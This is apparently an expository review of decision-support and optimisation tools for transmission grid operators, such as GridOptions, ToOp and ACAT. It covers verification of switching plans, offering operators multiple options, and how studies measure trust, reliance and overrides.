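A target that passes every check so far may still be impossible to reach safely. *Network Topology Reconfiguration* (Morsy, Stiasny and colleagues, 2026) gives an example on a 5-bus grid in which the best plan changes both the plant outputs and the layout of a substation. Changing the outputs first loads one line to 112% of its limit, while switching the substation first loads a different line to 105%.

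A third sequence works, in which the operator moves the plants to intermediate outputs that are safe in both layouts, switches layouts, and then moves the plants to their final outputs. Sometimes no such intermediate outputs exist, and the operator has to go through other layouts first. Morsy and colleagues add that some targets may be impossible to reach from the current state.

Their method checks each intermediate grid state with AC equations, but not the moment of switching between states. A checked sequence can also become outdated while operators carry it out, for example if demand changes or a breaker fails to open. Since each step in their plans is either a switching action or a redispatch, an operator can confirm its effect before ordering the next. After each step, the tool should rerun its checks from the measured state.

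### Wrong models, wrong measurements and unfamiliar situations

A recommended mode can pass all these checks and still be wrong if the computer model no longer matches the grid. If the model has the wrong impedance for a line, the error is visible before anyone acts because the calculated flows differ from the measured ones. But comparing flows doesn't reveal a wrong limit. If heat has reduced a line's safe capacity from 100 to 90 MW but the model still uses 100, the line-full mode sends 100 MW down the line and the meter readings match the tool's prediction.

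Errors in the dynamic model can stay hidden until a disturbance occurs. Mukherjee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy*, simulated 20 connected generators with two sets of parameters. With strong damping and tight connections, the oscillations died out in about 3 seconds. With weaker damping and looser connections, they lasted well beyond 8 seconds. An operator whose model used the first set while the grid matched the second would wrongly expect a disturbance to fade quickly.

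TSOs look for such errors by replaying a recorded disturbance in the simulator and comparing the result with the recording. Mukherjee and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the remaining difference, which reduced the error on a 68-bus grid by 86–88%. However, their "real" grid was also a simulation, and they trained on 1,000 disturbances, probably far more than a TSO has recorded under comparable conditions.

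Measurement errors affect both the recommendation and its check. Suppose the town draws 104 MW but its meter reads 99 MW. The tool chooses "A carries the town", the simulator predicts 99 MW on the line, and the plan passes. If A automatically supplies the missing 5 MW, the line carries 104 MW. An operator could notice the discrepancy by comparing the line's own meter with the predicted flow.

Small errors in input data can also have large effects on a learned controller. In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) changed the demand and renewable output reported to a voltage controller by at most 5%. The controller's decisions then took the grid outside its safe range, with violations more than three times those under a conventional model-based controller. The researchers chose the errors deliberately, as an attacker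 would, so errors from faulty meters should do less harm. A simulator with correct data would reveal the bad decision, but one that receives the same false data might not.

Situations outside the training data are easier to catch if the modes are exact active sets, because a wrong candidate fails the test. The tool can then run the full calculation instead. Merged modes and trees that imitate a neural controller have no equivalent test, so a plan based on them may pass the physical checks and still be a poor choice. The builder can add a warning for inputs outside the training range, but it won't catch a new combination of values that are each within that range.

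### Whether verification makes readable modes unnecessary

If a simulator can test any recommendation, it may not matter whether anyone understands how it was produced. Donnot, Guyon and colleagues (2017) proposed such a design at the French transmission system operator RTE in *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support*. Neural networks would learn from past switching decisions and suggest new ones, and a simulator would test every action before a human operator saw it. The researchers expected operators to accept the suggestions partly because operators could check them with their usual tools.

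There are good reasons to check a recommended mode before acting on it. Misra and colleagues' proof works for any candidate mode, whatever its source. Operators already test their own ideas in a simulator, and a simulation in 2006 would have exposed the error in the busbar coupling.

The usual objection to simulator checks is that they find only the failures someone has modelled. Donnot and colleagues note that operators may avoid a breaker they know is in bad condition, although no security calculation takes this into account. A network trained on the operators' decisions might learn to avoid the breaker too, but nobody could tell from its output whether it had. Checks can also be made less strict to save computation. To extract past remedial actions from RTE's archive, the researchers replaced the N-1 check with a rule that every line stay below 95% of its limit, because the full check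 would have taken about 10,000 times as much computation.

This reply shows that passing a simulation is not enough, but it doesn't show that readable modes catch what the simulation misses. A mode comes from the same model and measurements as the simulation, so when the meter wrongly reads 99 MW, "A carries the town" is just as wrong as the plan behind it. The operator with the bad breaker needs only a list of the switches involved, which a black-box tool can also provide. No label would reveal that the generators' damping is weaker than the model assumes.

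Readability could help when the operator has information that the tool lacks. A large grid has thousands of flows to compare, and the mode identifies the few limits on which the plan depends. An operator who reads "the northern corridor is full" can check that corridor's meters first. A readable rule can also help by showing which inputs led to the choice of mode. If a decision tree chose the mode because demand in one district was below 50 MW, an operator who knows that the district's meter has been faulty since morning has good reason to reject the recommendation, even though it passed every check. The final plan and its simulated flows would not show how much had depended on that meter.

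The argument for readable modes is therefore strongest for faulty inputs that operators can recognise, and weak for model errors that nobody in the control room knows about. Software can also do some of this checking, for example by comparing predicted and measured flows and warning when they differ. The benefit of a readable mode is the additional errors that operators catch, and none of these studies tested this by showing an operator a wrong recommendation that had been fully verified.

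## Showing options so that the operator still decides

When a tool offers only one plan, the operator still has to accept or reject it, even if it has passed every check. To find out whether another plan would be better, they have to develop one themselves, which is the work the tool should save them. A tool can instead show several workable plans, with the evidence for and against each, and let the operator choose.

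Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues for this second design, which he calls evaluative AI. It supplies evidence for and against several hypotheses without recommending one. In the usual design, software gives an answer and then explains why it is correct. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study that builds on Miller's idea, calls this "recommend and defend". Miller does not want to abolish recommendations, which he thinks may be the best way to improve decisions that people make at scale.

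Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea using a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e, its usual form is:

woe = ln [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

Suppose the hypothesis is that the northern corridor will overload this evening. If the forecast showed strong wind on 60% of past evenings with an overload and on 20% of the others, strong wind has a weight of ln(60/20), or about 1.1, in favour of the hypothesis. If low demand preceded 25% of the overloads and 50% of the other evenings, its weight is ln(25/50), or about −0.7, which counts against the hypothesis. The tool would show both weights and let the operator judge.

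In Le and colleagues' experiments, people who saw such evidence decided more accurately and relied less on the software than people who received a recommendation or only an explanation. But they ignored correct help (under-reliance) slightly more often than people who received a recommendation.

Weighing evidence also takes more effort, and people may prefer a simple answer. The fire commanders whom Klein and colleagues interviewed seldom compared options, so experienced operators may have to work against habit when they are given a list. Operators have time to compare options the evening before, but they did not have time at Landesbergen at 22:08.

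### How GridOptions builds its list

TenneT built its tool GridOptions for use on the evening before the day of operation. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version. Congestion in the Netherlands had led to refused grid connections, postponed maintenance and higher redispatch costs, while most possible switching actions remained unexplored. The tool covers nine controllable substations in a part of the 110 kV grid where new solar parks have changed the usual flows.

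Its inputs are TenneT's own grid model and the forecasts of generation and demand for the next day. Its output is a set of strategies, each of which assigns a substation layout to every time step of that day. "Keep all busbar couplers closed until 16:00, open one until 21:00, then close it again" would be a strategy. The tool tries to keep five quantities low:

- the line loading on the intact grid
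- the line loading after an outage
- the number of moments at which operators have to switch
- the number of open busbar couplers
- the amount of switching between one layout and the next

These aims conflict, since opening couplers may relieve a line but leaves the grid less connected. The tool looks for good compromises in five steps:

1. It calculates DC flows for every layout in scope at every time step, both for the intact grid and after each outage. At most three couplers may be open, and no single outage may cut off part of the grid.
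2. It discards layouts that break a limit at the time step in question. From the rest, it first picks the layout that stays within limits for longest. It then turns to the time step with the fewest picked layouts, adds the longest-lasting one available there, and repeats this until every time step has enough.
3. It gives the five aims random weights and finds the day plans with the lowest weighted cost. It does this for many sets of weights, and adds the plans that keep one layout all day.
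4. It groups the plans by the substations they affect. From each group it takes the best plan for each aim, the best on average and a few with the least frequent switching. This leaves about 20 to 30 strategies.
5. It recalculates these with AC equations, including outages, in the simulator that operators already use.

Step 3 is a shortest-path calculation, like finding the quickest route on a road map. Suppose the most heavily loaded line reaches 80%, 98% and 82% in three successive hours under layout P, and 90%, 88% and 92% under layout Q. If a plan's score is the sum of these loadings, and lower is better, P scores 260 and Q scores 270. Using Q only in the second hour scores 250 plus a penalty for each of the two switching moments. If each penalty is 2 points, this plan is best, with 254. If each is 10, it is better to stay with P. The best-looking plan therefore depends on the weights,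 and the tool varies them because it has no information about the operator's priorities that evening.

GridOptions is a search and optimisation tool that uses no trained model, although its developers list artificial intelligence among the paper's keywords and later describe it as AI-based. Its list can be wrong because of a bad forecast, a wrong line limit or a filter that removes a useful plan, but not because tomorrow's conditions differ from training examples.

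### From the overview table to the switches

For *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) recorded three operators using GridOptions and broke their work into 20 steps. The operator first chooses the day and the version of the grid data. The tool then shows an overview table with a single strategy, in which all busbar couplers stay closed. For each time step, the table gives the highest loading with and without an outage, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark values above warning thresholds.

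The operator identifies the congested hours from this table, then opens a second table to see which lines or transformers exceed their limits and by how much. They add the tool's other strategies to the overview only after this check. They pick the one that looks best, inspect its loadings in the same detailed table and finally open a drawing of the substation that shows what to switch. Operators sometimes skipped the drawing because they already knew the switching actions.

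Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues consider this a form of evaluative AI, since the operator sees evidence about a range of options instead of one plan to accept or reject. The description fits only in part, because Miller also proposes that software should help people examine their own hypotheses. GridOptions' specification requires its developers to compare new strategies with the ones operators already know, but an operator who thinks of a new plan during the evening cannot use the tool to compare it with the others.

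The filter in step 2 can also remove plans that an operator would accept. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis based on work at TenneT, reports that operators may temporarily let the loading calculated for an outage reach 100–120% of the limit, knowing that this outage would then cause an overload. A filter set at 100% would remove a simple plan that reaches 105% for one hour, even if an operator would have preferred it to a plan with three switching actions.

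### Keeping the best plan of each kind

The selection in step 4 is a simple case of quality-diversity optimisation, which looks for solutions that are both good and different from each other. An ordinary optimiser returns the best plan it finds, and the runners-up are often near-copies. MAP-Elites, a well-known quality-diversity method, avoids this by sorting plans into cells and keeping the best ones in each cell. Westerbeck and colleagues use a version of it in ToOp, the switching tool on trial at two European TSOs. It works as follows:

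1. Describe each plan by a few features. ToOp counts the disconnected lines or transformers (0 to 2), the substations split in two by opening a coupler (0 to 3) and the elements moved to another busbar (0 to 45). This gives 3 × 4 × 46 = 552 cells.
2. Start with the present layout, and produce new plans by adding, removing or replacing a switching action at random, or by combining two existing plans.
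3. Calculate the DC flows of each new plan, including after outages, and give it a penalty. For one of the two grids this is the total overload in megawatts, plus 200 for each line overloaded on the intact grid and 50 for each line overloaded after an outage.
4. Put the plan in the cell that matches its features, where it competes only with plans of the same kind.
5. Repeat until the time is up. Every few seconds, send the current plans from across the cells to the AC checks, which run while the search continues.

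Suppose a plan splits one substation and leaves 900 MW of overload on two lines after outages. Its penalty is 900 + 2 × 50 = 1,000. A second plan that splits three substations and has a penalty of 700 does not replace the first, because the two are in different cells. The operator can then see what the extra switching would gain.

ToOp does not learn from past data either, and it starts each run from scratch. Westerbeck and colleagues sort plans by how much switching they require because it is hard to quantify the downside of moving away from the fully connected grid that operators know well.

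### ToOp's results on two real grids

According to the ToOp paper, planners in Germany have about 45 minutes to choose switching actions by hand, and those in Belgium aim for under 30. The tool has to finish within 15 minutes to leave time for review. The paper does not name the TSOs in the trial. Two of its three authors work at Elia Group, which owns the Belgian TSO Elia and the German TSO 50Hertz.

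Loading the grid data took seven of those minutes, and start-up and display took another two. That left five minutes for AC checks. The DC search ran alongside them but stopped after three minutes, because layouts found later were unlikely to be checked in time. In those three minutes, the search tried 768,064 layouts on the first grid, which has 1,526 lines and transformers and 67 switchable substations. It tried 512,128 on the second, which has 872 lines and transformers and 50 switchable substations. The first grid allows about 10^19 combinations, but the best penalty stopped improving after about a quarter of the search time.

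On the second grid, only 16.9% of the candidates passed the AC checks, but that still left 133 layouts. The table shows the lowest overload for each combination of splits and disconnections, in megawatts added up over all lines:

| Substations split | No disconnection | One disconnection | Two disconnections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,637 (before) | 1,416 | 918 |
| 1 | 2,171 | 1,351 | 909 |
| 2 | 2,182 | 1,417 | 905 |
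| 3 | 1,730 | 1,457 | 908 |

A single-answer optimiser would return the plan with two disconnections and two splits, which achieves 905 MW. Two disconnections alone achieve 918 MW. The researchers expect operators to prefer the simpler plan, because the 13 MW difference barely exceeds typical forecast errors and every extra switching action adds risk. None of these plans removes the overload, so planners would still need redispatch for the rest.

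On the first grid, the overload fell from 1,269 to about 160 MW, but no single split or disconnection helped. The simplest useful plans combined two splits, or one split with two disconnections. An operator who tests one action at a time, as Marot and colleagues described, would reject each part of such a plan, which is a strong argument for searching combinations by computer.

Each result comes from one moment of one historical day, and the researchers warn that other moments on the same grid give vastly different results. In May 2026, planners at the two TSOs were still evaluating the tool, so there were no figures yet for redispatch savings in operation.

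### A complete menu for one day

A search that tries random changes may miss good plans, which operators then cannot choose. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, measured how serious this can be by calculating every best compromise (Pareto-optimal plan) for one day on part of the Dutch grid. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. Their four aims were to minimise the worst line loading after an outage, the largest number of couplers open at once, the number of layout changes, and the hours spent away from the layout with all couplers closed.

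With at least 19,590 permitted layouts in every hour, a day allows more than 10^100 sequences. To make the problem manageable, the method treats consecutive hours with the same layout as one block. A 24-hour day contains only 300 possible blocks, and there are 253 ways to place two layout changes in it. The method can find the best layout for each block in advance. Once the flows were available, it took less than three minutes for the whole day.

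The 163,807,652 best-compromise plans produced only 83 different combinations of the four values. Keeping the worst loading at about 80% took three open couplers and five layout changes. Every plan that stayed below 100% avoided the all-closed layout for the whole day, but some needed only one layout change and others never had more than two couplers open.

The researchers also ran an evolutionary algorithm, which improves plans through random changes, for up to 30 minutes on the same day. Its best version found 9 of the 83 compromises and no plan below 100%. An operator who saw only that list would have concluded that switching could not remove the overloads, and might have paid for redispatch instead. ToOp uses a different evolutionary method on other grids, so this result does not measure what ToOp misses. Groeneveld and colleagues did not compare their method with GridOptions.

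The random weights in GridOptions could cause a similar gap. Suppose one plan has no layout changes and a worst loading of 98%, a second has one change and 92%, and a third has two changes and 80%. The second plan never ranks first under any weighting of loading against changes, although an operator might well prefer it. GridOptions keeps several plans for each set of weights, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

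The menu is complete only for the permitted layouts and the calculation used to produce it. Groeneveld and colleagues chose a single day because it was highly congested, treated the forecast as certain and used DC equations without an AC check. Some of the 83 compromises might fail on the real grid, and a less congested day could have a much shorter list.

### Plans from a trained controller

Learned tools can also let the operator choose between plans. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, trained a neural network by trial and error on a simulated grid with 118 substations and combined it with an optimiser for redispatch. The operator sets a preference between 0 (only redispatch) and 1 (only switching), and can run the same day with several settings. The table shows averages over about 245 congested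 days, with congestion as a share of the congestion without any action, switching as a share of that in the switching-only plan, and redispatch as a share of that in the redispatch-only plan.

| Preference | Congestion left | Switching | Redispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.48% | 2.8% | 95.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.39% | 56.6% | 20.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.37% | 84.6% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

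Moving the setting from 0 to 0.25 changes hardly anything, but moving it from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts redispatch by almost four fifths. An operator could not guess this from the setting's value, so it is more useful to show the finished plans side by side than to show the setting.

In *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control*, El Manyari and colleagues (2025) tested a learned planner on historical data from TenneT. Once trained, it produced day-ahead plans in four to seven minutes. Such a planner does much of its computation during training, but it may perform worse on days that differ from its training data. An operator therefore needs to know whether a tool uses a trained model, which is not clear from the term "AI-based".

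### How strategies differ from operating modes

A strategy is a timetable of operating modes, which here are substation layouts. The binding limits can still change from hour to hour while the layout stays the same. Like a list of active sets, a list of strategies reduces a huge number of possibilities to a few distinct patterns that someone can name and test.

But several strategies can all be right, so an operator choosing between them has to decide how much switching a lower loading is worth, and no calculation can reject a poor trade-off. In DC optimal power flow, the cheapest plan determines the active set, so apart from ties there is one right answer. The operator's task there is to notice if the tool has got it wrong, which a calculation will usually show.

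Strategies also lack the familiarity that made modes attractive, because GridOptions compiles a new list each day, while operators can learn a fixed list of modes over the years. In *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations*, Bastianel, Ergun and Roald (2026) select a small set of substation layouts that captures the savings from switching across many patterns of demand and renewable output, and test it on a 118-bus grid. Operators could learn such a set and still choose from it each evening.

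### Number, order and timing of options

None of these studies compared lists of different lengths or orders, so designers have little evidence for choosing either. The GridOptions developers cut their list partly because operators could not take in the full one, but even 20 to 30 strategies is a lot to compare. Showing one plan for each of the 83 compromises on the Dutch day would give operators even more to compare and still leave out alternatives, because each compromise stands for about two million plans on average, which may involve different substations. An operator with a maintenance crew at one substation needs an alternative elsewhere, even if both plans score the same. Grouping by substation, as GridOptions does, therefore seems a better way to shorten the list than keeping the highest scores.

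Any order in which plans are listed favours some aim. If ToOp's designers sorted plans by remaining overload, the simple 918 MW plan would appear below several more complicated ones. An operator could avoid this by choosing which column to sort by.

By default, GridOptions shows the strategy with all couplers closed, which operators prefer whenever it is workable. This lets the operator see what will go wrong if nobody acts and form a view of the problem before seeing any remedy. Showing the best-scoring plan first instead would save time, but the operator might then look only at the overloads that this plan fixes. The better choice probably depends on how much time is left.

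Forecast errors can change the ranking, so a list should show how each plan performs if the forecast is wrong. Fuxjäger and colleagues made switching plans for one forecast and tested them with all wind output 10% higher or lower, and with wind shifted between the east and west of the grid. More than 75% of the actions still reduced congestion, but a few made it much worse than doing nothing. An overview table built on one forecast would not show which ones, but a column with the worst loading across several forecasts would reveal some of them.

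### Letting the operator steer the search

GridOptions works in what its developers call the assistance mode, in which the tool offers options and the human decides and acts. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) want operators to be able to add conditions and have the tool search again. They call this arrangement teaming, and propose a different exchange between operator and tool for each time frame.

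After an unexpected outage, the operator names the affected region and asks for a plan within five minutes. The tool looks for layouts that would also survive a further failure. A few hours ahead, the operator might notice that most of the good strategies use the same layout at one substation. The operator fixes that layout, asks for the best addition at a second substation, and continues until they have a plan in stages, with later steps ready in case conditions worsen. A day ahead, the operator picks two forecasts that disagree, requests plans for each, and has the tool test each plan against the forecast it wasn't made for, after which they may decide to wait.

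These exchanges would let operators use knowledge that the tool lacks. But in the staged approach, an operator who decides on one substation at a time could miss splits that only help in combination. On ToOp's first grid, two splits together solved most of the problem, but neither helped alone. The tool could reduce this risk by also searching without the operator's conditions and showing how much those conditions worsen the result.

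Koster and colleagues based their proposal on two sessions in TenneT's control room, where operators explained their reasoning aloud as they worked. They drew an interface with a timeline of expected congestion, a panel for chosen plans and another for repeated searches, but their paper reports no trial of it with operators. Koster's thesis also includes expert feedback on the final design, which can reveal impractical features. To find out whether steering leads to better decisions, a trial would have to record operators' choices with and without the extra searches.

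## Measuring trust and override, and what studies of grid operators found

A trial of a decision tool has to record both trust and reliance. Trust is what operators say or believe about the tool's reliability, and reliance is what they do with its recommendations. An override is a decision to reject or change a recommendation. Overrides are easy to count, and a team that never overrides the tool may not be checking its recommendations. But the override rate doesn't show whether operators rejected the right recommendations.

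### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose two teams each judge the same 160 recommendations in a simulator, 8 of them faulty. Team one overrides 17, including 5 of the faulty ones. Team two also overrides 17, but all of those are sound, so it accepts all 8 faulty ones. The last column shows a third team that accepts all 160.

| | Team one | Team two | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
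| Override rate | 10.6% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Needless overrides, of 152 sound recommendations | 12 (7.9%) | 17 (11.2%) | 0 |
| Missed faults, of 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 8 (100%) | 8 (100%) |
| Right decisions, of 160 | 145 (90.6%) | 135 (84.4%) | 152 (95%) |

The override rate doesn't distinguish team one from team two. The share of right decisions is a worse measure, because the team that checks nothing scores highest on it. Team one makes 12 needless overrides and catches 5 more faults than that team, so it does better only if a missed fault does more than 2.4 times the harm of a needless override. This is likely on a grid, since a needless override may mean some extra redispatch, while a missed fault can overload a line.

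Researchers often report such figures anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people making decisions with advice from software. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decisions. Eight reported how often people agreed with the advice, and eight how often people changed their minds after seeing it. Neither the rate of agreement nor the rate of changed minds shows whether the advice was correct. Thirteen experiments measured over-reliance (accepting wrong advice), and eight measured under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). These correspond to the missed faults and needless overrides in the table.

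Eight faults are also very few. Suppose a team catches all 8. If its true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of catching all of them is (1 − p)^8. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% level:

(1 − p)^8 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 0.31

A team that caught all 8 faults might therefore still miss up to 31% of faults in the long run. For team one, which missed 3 of 8, a 95% interval for the miss rate is about 9% to 76%. To show that its miss rate is below 5%, a team would have to catch 59 faults in a row. If 5% of recommendations are faulty, that takes 1,180 recommendations, or nearly 200 hours at ten minutes each. The cases are also seldom independent. If all 8 faults are of the same type, or one operator judges them all, the result is weaker evidence about other faults and other operators.

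### Planting faulty recommendations

In live operation, nobody has a list of the faulty recommendations. The effects of a rejected plan are never observed, and an accepted plan that violates N-1 security usually looks fine because no element fails while it is in use. A trial therefore needs seeded faults, which are faulty recommendations that the researchers mix in with sound ones. The trial must run in a simulator, because no TSO could responsibly plant a dangerous plan in its control room.

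The result of a trial depends largely on which faults it uses. A plan that overloads a line in an AC calculation is a poor test, since the tool's own check should remove it before an operator sees it. Faults that pass the check, such as a meter that reads too low or a line limit that is out of date, are better tests. But the operator must also have some way to notice the fault, such as a second meter or a note from the previous shift, or the trial will only measure luck. If faults are too frequent, appearing in half of the recommendations for example, operators will soon suspect them all and catch more faults than they would in practice.

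Koster's thesis describes an incident that could serve as a model. In TenneT's control room, Koster watched the loading of one branch of the grid rise to 110% and then 120% of its limit, although the forecast showed no congestion. The senior operator tested two switching options in the simulator, but neither relieved the overload enough, and redispatch was too slow. The operator then isolated a section of the grid, which removed the overload but sacrificed N-1 security, and ordered redispatch from two producers as a lasting remedy. While waiting, the operator compared production forecasts with measurements and found that a plant with a declared output of 0 MW was producing 70 MW.

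A strategy calculated from that declaration could have passed every check and still been wrong. Anyone who compared two screens could have seen the evidence, but the operator looked for it only after the overload appeared. The case also shows why an override log should record the reason for each override. An operator who abandons last night's plan because a plant is producing 70 MW more than declared may not think the plan was bad when the tool made it.

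Tools that offer a list of strategies need a different study design, because there is no single recommendation to override. The researchers could plant a strategy that looks best in the overview table but depends on a doubtful forecast, and count how often operators choose it. They could also remove every good strategy from the list and see whether operators notice that they should choose none.

### Recording the decision before the advice

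A missed fault can come about in two ways. The operator may have had a good plan and given it up for the tool's bad one, or may have had no good plan to begin with. To separate these cases, researchers ask people for a decision first, then show the advice and let them revise it. According to Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments did this. They describe two measures that follow from it:

relative AI reliance = corrected decisions / cases where the first decision was wrong and the advice right

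relative self-reliance = right decisions kept / cases where the first decision was right and the advice wrong

Suppose team one had written down its own plan before each of the 160 recommendations. Among the 152 sound recommendations, its first plan was wrong in 30 cases, and it switched to the tool's plan in 20 of them, so its relative AI reliance is 20/30, or 67%. It kept its own wrong plan in the other 10, which account for 10 of its 12 needless overrides. The other 2 did no harm because its own plan differed from the tool's but was equally sound. Among the 8 faulty recommendations, its first plan was right in 6 cases and it kept that plan in 5, so its relative self-reliance is 5/6, or 83%.

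So the team gave up a good plan on the tool's advice only once. In the other two missed faults, the team's plan and the tool's were both wrong, and both measures exclude these cases. That makes sense for research on how advice sways people, but a TSO also needs the simple count of missed faults, because the overload is the same whether the wrong plan came first from the team or the tool.

Asking operators for a plan before they see the recommendation takes extra time in a control room, and it will probably make them look at the recommendation more critically. A trial could ask for a first plan in only some of the cases and compare the miss rates with and without one. Grid problems often have several acceptable solutions, so researchers need a rule for scoring plans, such as by remaining overloads and cost, before they can call any decision right or wrong.

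### How reliance changes with use

Operators may use a tool differently as they gain experience with it. They may stop checking a tool that is nearly always right, ignore one that has often given them poor advice, or gradually learn when it is reliable. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decision-making accounted for such changes. More than half of the 274 trials were medical.

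They define four effects. As a made-up example, suppose operators who have never had a tool solve 80% of a set of congestion problems, those using it for the first time solve 84%, those who have used it all year solve 78%, and those who lose it after a year solve 74%.

- The immediate effect compares first use with no use: 84 − 80 = +4 points.
- The habituation effect compares long use with first use: 78 − 84 = −6 points.
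- The global effect compares long use with no use: 78 − 80 = −2 points, which is the sum of the first two.
- The skilling effect compares operators who have lost the tool with those who never had it: 74 − 80 = −6 points.

A one-day trial of this tool would show an improvement of 4 points, although using it for a year makes decisions slightly worse. The skilling effect matters to a TSO because operators have to work without the tool when it or its data fail.

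To estimate all four, Wang and Baiocchi propose a staggered design in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different times. Switching the tool on and off between cases gives biased results if people's habits change, because the tool has already influenced how they handle the cases without it. The staggered design needs many participants, though, and TenneT's GridOptions had eight users at the time of its user study. Several TSOs would have to pool their operators to get useful estimates.

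### Eight operators and GridOptions

That study, by Viebahn and colleagues, is unusual because every user took part. All eight senior operators had individual sessions in the control room, where each filled in a questionnaire on trust and acceptance and worked through 11 sub-tasks, such as finding the right table. The researchers recorded whether the operator completed each sub-task alone, completed it with help or failed. Later, three of the eight used the tool freely on a few broader tasks, then rated its usability and their own workload. All scores run from 0 to 100.

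| Measure | Score | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |
| Match with the steps the designers expected | 100 | 3 |
| Similarity between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

None of the eight operators failed a sub-task. Four needed no help, two had a question about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often. This is good evidence that TenneT's operators can work the tool, since the eight were the whole user group, but operators at another TSO might do worse.

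The usability and workload scores are weaker evidence. The researchers chose two of the three operators because they had done excellently on the sub-tasks, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the ratings. They included the third, who had done less well, to check whether this made a difference. All three gave a workload score of 0, so a better tool could not score lower. The session was calm, and the operators did not rate the same work without GridOptions, so the scores don't show that the tool reduced their workload. On the usability questionnaire, the only favourable statement that did not score high was that the tool is well integrated, which the operators rated 3 to 4 out of 5. That fits Koster's observation that operators move between many separate systems.

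The trust score reflects the operators' attitude to AI tools in general as well as to this one. The operators had little experience with such tools and were neutral about relying on them, but thought they could help. They disagreed about how much transparency they needed. Whether 69.2 is an appropriate level of trust depends on how often the tool is right. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

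None of the scores measures the quality of a decision. An operator succeeded at a sub-task by taking the correct step in the interface. The tool always offered good strategies, so the trial could not have found a missed fault like the one in the earlier example. The researchers acknowledge that the AI never gave "a less ideal solution" and suggest that future tests include such a situation. They also expect that people with less trust might check the tool more, and that a stressful situation might change the results. The study does not report how often operators rejected all the strategies on offer.

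The evaluators were not independent of the tool. Two of the five authors worked at TenneT, including Jan Viebahn, who also led the paper that introduced GridOptions. According to that paper, Viebahn and colleagues had developed the interface with operators, so some of the eight may have been rating a design they had helped to shape.

Koster watched eight operators of the 110 and 150 kV grid during the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next, and spoke with four of them. They consulted GridOptions to compare its strategies with their own judgement. Before a decision, they checked forecasts against measurements and other systems because they are responsible for the result. The forecasts were updated only every one to three hours and included no reason for a predicted problem. Koster describes this checking as a heavy burden on time and attention, and in the middle of a congestion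 event operators sometimes watched only the display of line loadings. These operators do check, at least when they have time, but how often their checks would catch a bad strategy is unknown because Koster did not count acceptances or rejections.

### One engineer and ACAT

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States developed and tested ACAT, a tool that does learn from data. ACAT recommends remedies when a calculation shows that the loss of one grid element would violate a limit. An algorithm compares the present situation with known stable ones and builds a sequence of actions, and a neural network checks whether these actions would cause new violations. ACAT was an early prototype, trained for a single grid with a fixed layout.

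Two papers from 2022 appear to describe the same experiment. Both had a single participant, who was not a serving operator. The pandemic had made operators hard to recruit. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes him as a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and had experience of real-time control room operation.

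He worked in a replica control room on a simulated 118-bus grid. After a training session, he had to resolve seven scenarios: three easy, three medium and one hard. He did each with and without ACAT, on different days, and had a printed operations manual throughout. A large monitor showed ACAT's recommendation as text, which he was free to ignore. The fuller paper, by Wenskovitch and colleagues, gives his times and a penalty for how much he changed the grid, where lower is better. The table shows his first run without ACAT and his run with it, ordered by scenario difficulty.

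| Scenario | Seconds without ACAT | Seconds with ACAT | Penalty without | Penalty with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High voltage, north (easy) | 591 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| High voltage, west (easy) | 462 | 103 | 77 | 296 |
| Line overloads, west (easy) | 417 | 630 | 568 | 491 |
| Transformer loss, south (medium) | 468 | 918 | 369 | 182 |
| Risk of voltage collapse, north (medium) | 605 | 721 | 448 | 592 |
| Voltage collapse, west (medium) | 289 | 148 | 203 | 370 |
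| Possible blackout (hard) | 560 | 746 | 565 | 876 |

He was slower with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios, and in four he also made clearly larger changes to the grid. He took 0 seconds with ACAT in the first row because he had already solved that scenario twice without it and entered the solution from memory. His average time was slightly shorter with ACAT (467 seconds against 485) if that row is included, but longer (544 against 467) if it is left out. The researchers found no statistically significant effect of ACAT on his times.

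The strongest evidence for ACAT comes from the transformer scenario, where the penalty fell from 369 to 182. The researchers conclude that the tool objectively helped him there. However, he had already met this scenario without ACAT, and the penalty also fell, to 285, in a repeat run without it. Practice could therefore explain part of the improvement.

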